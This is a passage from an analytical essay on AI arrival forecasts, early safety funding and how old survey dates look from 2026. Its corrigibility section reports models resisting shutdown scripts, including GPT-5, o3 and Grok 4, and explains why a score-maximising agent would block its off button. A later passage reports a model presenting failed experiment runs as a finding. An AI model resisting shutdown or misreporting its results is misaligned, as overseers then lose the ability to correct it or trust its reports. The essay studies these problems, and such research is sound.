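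Several people replied to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on LessWrong. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at the Berkeley centre, accepted that a median of roughly thirty years and a 10% risk were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that these beliefs had much effect on its grants for technical research. He argued that people nearly always prefer to act on the cases in which AI comes early or is especially dangerous, because those cases are easier to influence. He also recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder did not want grantees to adapt their views to its own.

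Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety organisation Redwood Research, went further. He believed that most of Open Philanthropy's money for AI safety had gone to work aimed at AI arriving within thirty years or at a risk above 10%. As evidence he cited Karnofsky's 2016 remark that the cause was such a high priority because of the chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He thought that Open Philanthropy's programme would have been massively different if it had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than thirty years away and the risk below 10%.

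Karnofsky repeated the probabilities he had published in 2021: at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He now thought the chance by about 2031 was above 50%, and granted that his earlier estimates might count as bad ones. But he wrote that even a 10% chance by 2036 had felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action". While he oversaw the AI work between 2016 and 2022, he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained.

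Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He cared about whether the world would have taken the danger more seriously if Open Philanthropy had never existed, and he suspected that it would have. He added that when funders tell researchers that AI is probably many years off but that they want some papers just in case, they tend to get papers that do more harm than good.

Everyone in this argument had something at stake. Karnofsky was defending his own record, Open Philanthropy had funded both Shlegeris's organisation and the centre where Shah used to work, and Yudkowsky's institute had wanted more money than it received. The best evidence is therefore the 2016 statement, which Karnofsky published before anyone was arguing about his record. It clearly supports the claim that the chance of early arrival affected the funding, but it cannot show that most of the later grants were aimed at early arrival. Shlegeris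 offered only his general impression as support for that.

The charge against Oxford is weaker. Toby Ord reported under the same post that in 2017 he had asked eight well-known members of the Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for general AI. The years by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The median was 2034, only 17 years away. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, admitted that he had been wrong about timing, but remembered people around Open Philanthropy as generally expecting AI sooner than the forecast in Cotra's report.

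The parties also disagreed about what was supposed to arrive. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra meant software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. A machine might do most jobs, or be capable of killing everyone, some time before the economy grew that fast. Her date of 2050 was therefore later than the date she would have given for the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. Another commenter, however, guessed that she would have given an even later date, about 2056, for a machine able to kill everyone and run the economy alone.

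### When 10% is enough

In his reply, Karnofsky distinguished between good predictions and good decisions. He wrote that a trader needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge against unwanted risk, but not the exact probability of every future price. Similarly, a funder can forecast badly and still choose well if the choice would be good over a wide range of arrival dates. This argument holds only when a better forecast would have led to the same choice.

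Suppose an action costs c whether or not AI comes early, and prevents a loss of B if it does. The action is worth taking if the probability of early arrival is greater than c/B. A funder who puts that probability at 10% should take every action that costs less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. At 50%, the limit rises to half the loss.

Even a low probability of early HLMI was enough to justify research grants, at least on optimistic assumptions about what they achieve. If $100 million removes 0.1% of the risk, it does more good than the charity as soon as the chance of HLMI by 2033 exceeds about 3.5%. A funder who put that chance at 10% and one who put it at 50% would both have made the grants. The second might have spent more, and faster, but Karnofsky does not think this would have helped. He recalled that many people who expected AI soonest wanted more money for technical research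 and less for policy, and that some seemed to measure success by the amount given away. He would not want Open Philanthropy to have followed them even if AI were now only a year away. Nobody can check whether he is right, because the other grants were never made.

More drastic measures need a higher probability to justify them. If halting AI development for several years does a quarter as much harm as the loss it would prevent, it is justified at a probability of 50% but not at 10%. Ordering everyone into lifeboats is a measure of this kind. Yudkowsky is therefore right that conceding a 10% chance is no substitute for believing the chance is 50%. His complaint applies more strongly to Open Philanthropy's public statements than to its grants, because a 10% chance was already enough to justify the grants.

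Karnofsky's case shows that a funder can hold a long median and still act with some urgency. In 2021 his median was 39 years away, yet he was asking what to do if only three remained. To do this, a funder has to plan separately for early arrival, with its own list of the best available grants, because a plan built around the median would leave out most of those grants. But outsiders mostly saw the published dates and not the planning. Shah thought some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's opinions, mainly because of its reputation for careful thought. Another donor, or a student choosing a career, would have seen little reason to hurry if they had heard only of Cotra's 2050.

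## What money for safety research could buy before 2015

A funder who took the chance of early arrival seriously in 2013 still had to ask what the money would buy. Nobody could measure how far research would reduce the risk, but the field's budgets, its first open grants competition and what later became of its ideas give some evidence of what a few million dollars could do.

### A very small field

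Sebastian Farquhar added up the field's budgets in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). In 2014 nearly all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which together spent $1.75 million. Roughly half of it was FHI's study of long-term strategy, and the other half was MIRI's technical research, which "placed little emphasis on deep learning". The field's spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. The three-year total of $11.6 million is only slightly more than the hypothetical $100 million foundation would have spent in one year.

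Farquhar counted only organisations that worked explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. If an organisation also did other work, he used its list of projects to estimate the share that counted. He tried to assign money to the year people did the work, not the year a donor announced it. For companies, he asked around about how much time researchers gave to safety and assumed a cost of $300,000 a year per person. He left out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, because he found it hard to judge how much of it was relevant. He also left out near-term AI policy. His totals therefore cover only one small community's spending, and spending on useful research elsewhere may have been far higher.

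Spending nearly quadrupled in the two years to the end of 2016, but that figure also exaggerates the growth in research. Several key researchers moved from non-profits to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar thought such a move could make the same person about ten times as expensive. At the end of 2016 the four main groups employed only about a dozen people on technical safety research. The Berkeley institute still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them newly hired, and OpenAI and Google Brain had perhaps one each.

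### The first open competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. Its call for proposals, forwarded by Hibbard (2015) in *Request for proposals*, excluded work on making AI more capable. Almost 300 teams applied, and according to GiveWell they asked for nearly $100 million. The institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, an average of about $176,000 each, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, had announced about $7 million over three years, including Open Philanthropy's contribution.

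Some of the winners studied how AI systems could explain their decisions or learn what people want. Others worked on economics, or on keeping autonomous weapons under human control. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a small grant of $49,310 from the competition and another $8,700 from the Oxford institute. The money paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and a website.

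Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) contains the fullest assessment. By then the grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. He had little confidence in these judgements because he had not examined the projects in depth. Eight more grants went to people in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway.

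Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that academics might relabel their existing research as safety research and carry on as before. A larger fund would have made this more tempting. None of these figures measures how much risk the projects removed, and a count of papers is a particularly poor guide to that if researchers would have written some of them anyway.

### Working on a machine nobody could describe

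Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then Baidu, made the best-known objection to safety research in early 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he compared such research to working on overpopulation on Mars. He said people there might be dying of pollution in a few hundred years, and someone might ask how anyone could have failed to care, but nobody can usefully work on the problem yet. Hostile AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, he said, too far off for him to know how to "productively work on that".

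Ng thought human-level AI was distant because it would need very different algorithms. Translation programs had processed almost all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. A funder who accepted the surveys could reject Ng's dates, but his claim about algorithms is harder to dismiss. If human-level AI depended on algorithms that nobody had invented, safety research in 2015 might have been useless even if the AI arrived in 2025. However, AI that arrived so soon would probably have used ideas that already existed.

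Some safety researchers shared Ng's doubt about the algorithms. One team that won a grant to work out which safety research deserved money wrote in its summary that it did not expect dangerous systems to use the architectures of 2015. Ord called this problem nearsightedness.

The Berkeley institute's grant summary compared its research to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets. In 1903 Tsiolkovsky derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions and described how a multistage rocket could reach space, long before anyone could build one. The institute hoped to do the same for AI with simplified models and formal theory. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Tsiolkovsky could start from Newton's laws, while the institute was still trying to find laws of intelligence.

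Paul Christiano, another grant winner, later gave a more practical answer. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened*, Christiano suggested that general AI might come from existing methods, without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Researchers could then study the systems they had, and the work would be useful if he was right. A funder could have made the same bet in 2013. If neural networks had a one-in-five chance of being the route to general AI, research that applied only to them would have lost four fifths of its expected value but still been worth something.

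### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong introduced the term in a paper for a 2015 workshop. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their four requirements: the system should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

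These requirements are hard to reconcile with pursuing a goal. Suppose an agent will score 10 points if it keeps running and none if someone presses its off button. There is a 20% chance that someone will press it, and blocking the button loses the agent 1 point. The agent scores 8 on average if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it blocks it, so it will block the button if it maximises its average score. If the programmers award 12 points for being switched off, the agent will press the button itself. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to block or press the button, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks.

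The 2015 paper showed how difficult it was to define a goal that met all the requirements, and later researchers have worked on the same problem with revised requirements. Two papers from 2025, *Corrigibility Transformation* and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, use a more technical list of five. An agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not prevent the press, must not cause it, must ensure that any new agents it creates are corrigible, and must otherwise pursue its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* generalises the negative result by proving that no single reward function can satisfy all five criteria across a broad class of environments. *Corrigibility Transformation* presents a method that satisfies four of them, with an extension for newly created agents.

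Other philosophers have set fewer requirements. In 2024, Elliott Thornley dropped those about deception and repair. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since a system whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. He argues that the technical solutions considerably reduce a model's performance, but leaves open whether that loss is acceptable. He thinks the existing arguments have not yet shown that it is hard to design a competent system that people could shut down when its actions threatened a catastrophe.

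Researchers can now test the problem on real systems. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to shut down. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a way to turn any record of an AI system's actions into a shutdown test, still cites the 2015 paper.

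A citation shows that researchers found the paper useful, but it doesn't show that the paper made anything safer. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve themselves, and anyone who watched a model evade a shutdown script in 2025 would probably have stated the problem then if nobody had already. The paper gave the researchers who cited it a list of requirements and a warning that simple fixes fail, which may have saved them a year or two.

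### Learning what people want

The second line of work explored whether a system could learn what people want, since a safe goal is hard to write by hand. Three of the 37 projects developed ways to infer human preferences from behaviour. Christiano's project studied systems that would do what a human operator would have done if consulted. He thought this might combine the safety of human control with the speed of a machine, if the system predicted the operator's choices correctly.

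Christiano and several other safety researchers later developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Ngo traces the method from simple behaviours in toy environments to the language models that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of one model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. The researchers kept the aim of learning from people but used explicit judgements instead of studying behaviour, and they did not need a complete theory of human values to do this.

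No other safety idea from that time has been used as widely in practice as this one or gives critics a better reason to say that safety research did harm. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that the engineering differed very little from what someone trying to make AI more capable would have done. ChatGPT then brought many billions of dollars into AI. Christiano has replied that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The 2015 competition's rule against work on making AI more capable could hardly have settled the matter, because the method made models both more obedient and more useful.

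Opinions remain divided in 2026. One commenter under *What just happened* thinks Christiano and Amodei's approach has held up better than anyone else's predictions, and that technical safety research has become surprisingly good. Ngo found that judgement bizarre after a series of incidents in which AI systems had hacked autonomously.

### The logic that later researchers mostly left behind

Much of the Berkeley institute's early work concerned self-improving agents. Suppose an agent accepts a change only if it can prove that the new version will act safely, and the new version also relies on proofs. The agent must then trust that whatever the new version proves is true. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no sufficiently strong and consistent proof system can prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot justify this trust in the obvious way. One of the 2015 grants paid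 for software to test partial solutions to this problem.

Developers have since built general-purpose systems by training large neural networks, which do not choose their actions by proof. A contributor to one of the early results commented on *What just happened* that this research had little connection to the AIs people are now developing, though he still loved it as mathematics. An employee of the institute was more positive in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, calling the team "a slam dunk at the time" and crediting it with ideas that are now basic to discussions of agency. Both could be right, since a theory can change how people think about agents without helping them control a particular agent. The contributor's opinion deserves more weight because he was playing down his own work, while the employee was commenting on a fundraising appeal.

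Theory of this kind was also an odd thing for a donor worried about early arrival to fund. The team that studied funding priorities for the Future of Life Institute wrote that direct safety work is better if human-level AI comes soon, and that theory and building up the field's abilities matter more if it comes late. Yet in 2014 the field did little except theory and strategy. A donor who gave to the two existing institutes because of the 10% year would have funded mostly research suited to the 50% year or later.

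### Papers and people

Field building takes longer than writing papers, so the imaginary foundation allowed ten years for it. A few capable people can write a paper like the one on corrigibility in a year or two, but a student who began a doctorate in 2015 might not have been leading a research group until 2025. Experiments on leading models did come about ten years after the corrigibility paper, but only because they required capable models, whose development a safety funder did not want to speed up.

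The field has grown, and more than 300 people attended one alignment workshop in December 2025, according to *AI in 2025*. The early grants deserve only a little of the credit, because the same account describes an explosion of interest after ChatGPT. They probably did more to give newcomers experienced people to learn from. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, used money from the 2015 competition to run a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Open Philanthropy also believed that the competition had made safety research look more legitimate to academics in neighbouring fields.

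Suppose, for illustration, that safety research as a whole removes 1% of the risk each year. Early funding that puts the field one month ahead would then remove an additional 0.08%, more than twice the 0.035% needed to break even on $100 million, given a 10% chance of HLMI by 2033. But if the same funding also makes HLMI arrive a month sooner, the gain disappears. The value of the early work therefore depends on whether it advanced safety research by more time than it brought HLMI forward. Nobody has measured either effect, and even Ngo says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

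### Would more money have found people?

The nearly $100 million that applicants requested in 2015 probably overstates how much a large donor could have spent well. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) praises the proposals' overall quality but says that significantly fewer were very strong than the organisers' poll of reviewers had implied. Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million was enough to fund all the remaining proposals that the panel thought strongest. The best work therefore cost about $7 million over three years, or $2.3 million a year, less than a quarter of what the imaginary foundation had available.

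The competition's rules kept this figure low. The organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy thought this might have deterred some strong teams from leading institutions, and might partly explain why so few of the funded projects concerned deep learning. Many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the expected cost of one graduate student. The institute also paid its multi-year grants one year at a time, which made it harder for grantees to plan and hire. A funder who offered full salaries for several years could perhaps have spent two or three times as much on equally good work.

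Fewer people would have applied in 2013. *Superintelligence* had not come out, and GiveWell says that mainstream computer scientists gave the subject limited attention until the open letter of January 2015. Most of the people ready to use a grant already worked at the two institutes. Even in 2017, when several new research centres were receiving grants, Farquhar warned that the field's spending would grow less if those centres hired slowly.

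But money could have partly fixed the shortage of applicants. The volunteer-run Future of Life Institute organised the Puerto Rico conference quickly, and its deadline for first proposals fell less than two months after the end of January. A donor could have paid for such a conference in 2013, along with fellowships for students curious about the subject. Two or three million dollars a year was probably the most the field could have used well at first.

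## How the forecast dates look from December 2026

Most of the surveys available to donors before 2015 gave a 10% chance of arrival by a year that has now passed. Those median years range from 2020 at AGI-09 to 2025 in Kruel's interviews, and only the Oxford poll's 2028 is still ahead. The passing of these dates is weak evidence about the forecasts, because they gave arrival by then only a 10% chance. How close the machine is now matters more, and that depends on which kind of machine the respondents had in mind.

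### HLMI with and without manual work

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as machine intelligence that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. If nursing, cooking and roofing count among the professions, nothing built so far qualifies. Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control software, reports results up to 23 November in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). In one test with real robots, the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

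Progress has been fast, though. On five benchmarks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, the best system in August 2026 could do 25% of the tasks at least four times out of five, up from 17% a year earlier. Three months later it could do 43%. If the pace since September lasts another year, the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, for about $12 each, compared with about a quarter of them at the average pace of the last two years. The faster trend comes mostly from two models released eight days apart, and a robot that passes every benchmark task still can't necessarily do a roofer's job.

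Many readers would accept a narrower definition of HLMI, as AI that can do most of the work people do at a computer. The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of this. Its developers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The projects come from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

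In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model that reached 41.3% in November. Better models explain only part of the rise. By July the testers had added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 to spend $150 a project, against $50 for the other models. An employer could do both, so the gains are real, but these changes make the scores harder to compare.

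Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41.3% of the projects, so it still fails on most of them. The average also doesn't show how its successes are spread across fields. The model might do all the work in four fields out of ten and none in the rest, which would mean it had mastered some professions. But if it did four projects out of ten in every field, it would have mastered none, since a freelancer whose clients rejected six projects in ten would soon lose them.

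Tests in a real workplace suggest that the second case is closer to the truth. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the research organisation Epoch AI had given six models 11 tasks from its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a discovery about the models.

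Epoch had already removed basic chart-drawing from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the standard for an employee. Epoch is only one small employer, and its work is unusually demanding. Models do better on one of Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, which consists of tasks in banking, corporate law and consulting. The leading model scores 75.5%, but these tasks, too, are only parts of a job.

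The answer would change if "a typical human" meant an ordinary adult rather than a typical member of the profession. An ordinary adult cannot draft a merger agreement or animate a film, and would probably score close to zero on the Remote Labor Index. Current systems already outperform that person at most professions practised at a computer. Müller and Bostrom presumably meant the practitioner, because a machine that was only better at law than an ordinary adult would not replace any lawyers. But their wording doesn't settle it, and one of their respondents had complained about this phrase.

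On the stricter and more natural reading, HLMI has not arrived even for computer work, though it looks close. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities are very uneven.

Kruel's later wording allowed for uneven ability and covered only science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Before its release, Fable 5.2 helped Anthropic's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, and it designed three working electronic devices from scratch. One could reasonably say that the machine Kruel described exists now, a year after his interviewees' median 10% year and nine years before their median 50% year, though someone who gives more weight to the botched experiment at Epoch could reasonably disagree.

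### What became of the AGI-09 milestones

Respondents at AGI-09 gave dates for four separate achievements, so their forecasts are easier to check. The easiest achievement was solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, for which the median year was 2020 for a 10% chance and 2030 for a 50% chance. Models that can do hours of work for a law firm have plainly reached that level in anything a pupil does on paper. It is less clear whether they understand the physical world as well as a child does, as one respondent foresaw.

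The forecast years for the Turing test were 2020 and 2040. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reports the best-known recent version. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The judges were undergraduates in one round and paid online participants in another. A judge who guessed at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

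| System | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human considerably more often than they picked the actual human. When it wasn't instructed to play a character, they picked it 36% of the time.

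The experiment does not quite settle the forecast, because the researchers at AGI-09 had meant an hour's conversation, not five minutes. The large effect of the character instructions suggests that passing depended heavily on conversational manner. But models have improved greatly since GPT-4.5. Machines passed the five-minute test in 2025, and the best of them can probably now pass the hour-long one, five or six years after the median 10% year and well over a decade before the median 50% year.

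In the median forecasts, AI had a 10% chance of producing Nobel-quality science by 2020 and a 50% chance by 2045. During testing, Fable 5.2 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that lets a computer check every step. The physics is better evidence for this milestone, because formalising a known proof takes skill and stamina more than discovery.

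An actual prize would be a poor test because it can come decades after the work. Roger Penrose proved his theorem about black holes in 1965 and received a share of the Nobel Prize in Physics for it in 2020. A 2009 respondent who saw a machine that could answer questions specialists had left open would probably have said the milestone had been reached, or very nearly reached, in theoretical subjects. But much Nobel-winning work also requires years in a laboratory, where a machine still depends on people or on better robots.

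Linear interpolation between the median 10% and 50% years gives about a 20% chance of Nobel-quality work by 2026. Seven of the 21 respondents had expected it by 2029, and their forecasts now look better than the median forecast. The fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence in every area, has not been reached, as the respondents expected.

### How to score a forecast of 10%

On any natural reading of the term, HLMI had not arrived by the end of 2024. Suppose one expert had given it a 10% chance of arriving by then and another had given it no chance. The outcome favours the second expert by 1 to 0.9, because the second had put 100% on it and the first had put 90%. A donor who had trusted the two experts equally should now put the odds at about 53 to 47 in favour of the second.

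The same arithmetic counts much more heavily against confident forecasts of early arrival. Richard Loosemore told Kruel that he was 90% confident of success by 2025, which left 10% for failure. If one agrees that the machine he meant does not exist yet, the outcome favours the expert who said 0% over him by ten to one.

The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

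| Chance given to arrival by 2024 | Score if it did not arrive | Score if it had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The expert who said 0% scores better on this forecast by 0.01. If the true chance was 10%, though, the expert who said 10% would score better over many such forecasts, averaging 0.09 against 0.10, where lower is better. That expert would do slightly worse on about nine forecasts in ten and better by a larger margin on the other one.

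We can't tell from the single outcome between 2013 and 2024 whether the 10% was well calibrated. Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts because they make hundreds of them. If a set of independent events each had a stated 10% chance and none happened, it would take 29 of them to favour a forecast of 0% over one of 10% by more than 20 to 1. Müller and Bostrom's 170 answers, which all forecast the same event, are no substitute for such a set, and neither are the medians of four different surveys.

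HLMI's arrival would be far stronger evidence than its absence has been. Linear interpolation between the median years in TOP100's forecast gives a 16% chance of HLMI by 2028. If HLMI arrives in that year, the evidence will favour this forecast over a sceptic's forecast of 1% by a ratio of 16 to 1. Most of the evidence about the early part of the curve may therefore be still to come.

If the TOP100 experts had learned nothing since 2013 except that HLMI had not arrived, they should now put the 50% year at about 2053 instead of 2050. Their medians implied about a 13% chance of arrival by 2026, and removing that 13% and scaling up the rest gives the later date. The same calculation leaves a 12% chance of arrival between now and 2033. People who forecast AI today have instead moved their dates earlier because of what they have seen AI do.

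### Current forecasts and the old 50% years

Respondents in the old polls typically gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by a year between 2035 and 2050, depending on the poll. The table compares TOP100's 50% year, 2050, and its probability curve with more recent forecasts.

| Forecast | What arrives | Date or probability | What it implies about TOP100's dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | Somewhat too late |
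| The same survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 50% by 2116 | Much too early |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | AI at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution | 32% by 2040 | About right |
| Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Decades too late |

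The first two rows come from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. It asked about a machine that had to meet a stricter standard than Müller and Bostrom's, so a 50% year of 2047 for all tasks is a bigger shift toward early arrival than the three-year difference suggests. The answers about occupations point toward later arrival, though they too had become earlier since 2022, and the trend continued in AI Impacts' 2024 survey. All of these answers predate the models of 2025 and 2026, which limits their usefulness for judging the old polls.

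The large survey does help show whether TOP100's 29 replies could represent the field. Its respondents gave an average 9% chance that HLMI's effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction, compared with 8% in TOP100. Their median chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was 60%, compared with 50% in TOP100. According to AI Impacts, the invitation did not mention risk, so that worried people would be less likely to dominate the sample. It also reports that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. Agreement ten years later cannot prove that TOP100 was representative in 2013, but it makes a badly skewed sample less likely.

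The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did not ask for an HLMI date. It has more than 300 members, including computer scientists, economists and people who work on AI policy. They gave a 32% chance by 2040 to something close to Open Philanthropy's transformative AI, while TOP100's curve puts HLMI at about 35% by the same year. The median panel member expected white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, slower than the past trend. Employment can hold up for years after machines become able to do the work, so this is only loosely a forecast about HLMI. Taken at face value, the panel's forecasts leave the verdict on the old surveys roughly unchanged.

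Recent evidence suggests that the panel's forecasts were too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the AI progress of the previous eighteen months. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and by a modest amount. Todd has a stake in this result because he argued in 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, but he also rates his own forecasts as too slow.

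The most extreme row comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios and forecasts. The group expects that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development, AI will become so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. The 35–65% in the table is for a later stage, when AI can automate all white-collar work. AI at that stage would exceed HLMI for computer work, because it has to beat top experts, not just typical practitioners. TOP100's curve, adjusted for HLMI not having arrived yet, gives only about a 2% chance of HLMI by the end of 2027.

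Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR thought that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, the group calculates that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November 2026. Several simple extrapolations then put the arrival of the automated researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

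The argument for 2027 depends heavily on that one estimate for one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3 times, which would put AI's share at about 1.2 times and make the argument much weaker. AI Futures Project's dates also vary widely. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median for full automation of coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An AI that excels at research may still fail at the open-ended office work that the models could not do at Epoch.

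The old medians look late for computer work even if a reader heavily discounts the group's forecast. Suppose the reader gives that forecast a one-in-four chance of being sound, takes the 50% midpoint of its range, and otherwise uses the adjusted TOP100 curve. The chance of HLMI for computer work by the end of 2027 is then about 14%, seven times what the curve alone gives. The evidence is much thinner for HLMI that includes manual work, and 2040 could still be about right as the year by which its chance reaches 50%.

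### Hindsight and the decision of 2013

An early start looks wise in hindsight. A ten-year programme that began in 2014 would have finished in 2024, before HLMI on either reading. One that began in 2019 would finish in 2029, which may be too late for computer work if the AI Futures Project is right. But a funder in 2014 could not have known that the years between 2024 and 2029 would be so important, since TOP100's medians implied only about an 8% chance that HLMI would arrive in that period.

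If neural network research had stalled in 2015, the same early start would now look like a waste, even though the funder would have made it on the same evidence. A critic writing in 2020 could have cited the AGI-09 date to call the donors alarmist, and a supporter writing in 2026 can cite Fable 5.2 to call them prescient. Both would be judging the decision by an outcome the donors could not have known. The difference between a good prediction and a good decision applies to the critic and the supporter as much as to Karnofsky.

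It is fair to use hindsight to find evidence that was available at the time. Neural networks won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, and a funder in 2013 could have asked specialists whether the method might go much further. But this sign is easy to pick out now that everyone knows which method worked, so anyone who blames funders for missing it should also count the evidence for a later arrival, such as the slow progress that Hanson's respondents described in their subfields.

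Since 2022, AI experts' central estimates have more often been too late than too early, at least for work done on a computer, so a funder who sees a median of 2047 in a survey today has some reason to plan for an earlier date. Funders could not have drawn that lesson in 2013, when every prediction of human-level AI that had come due had failed.
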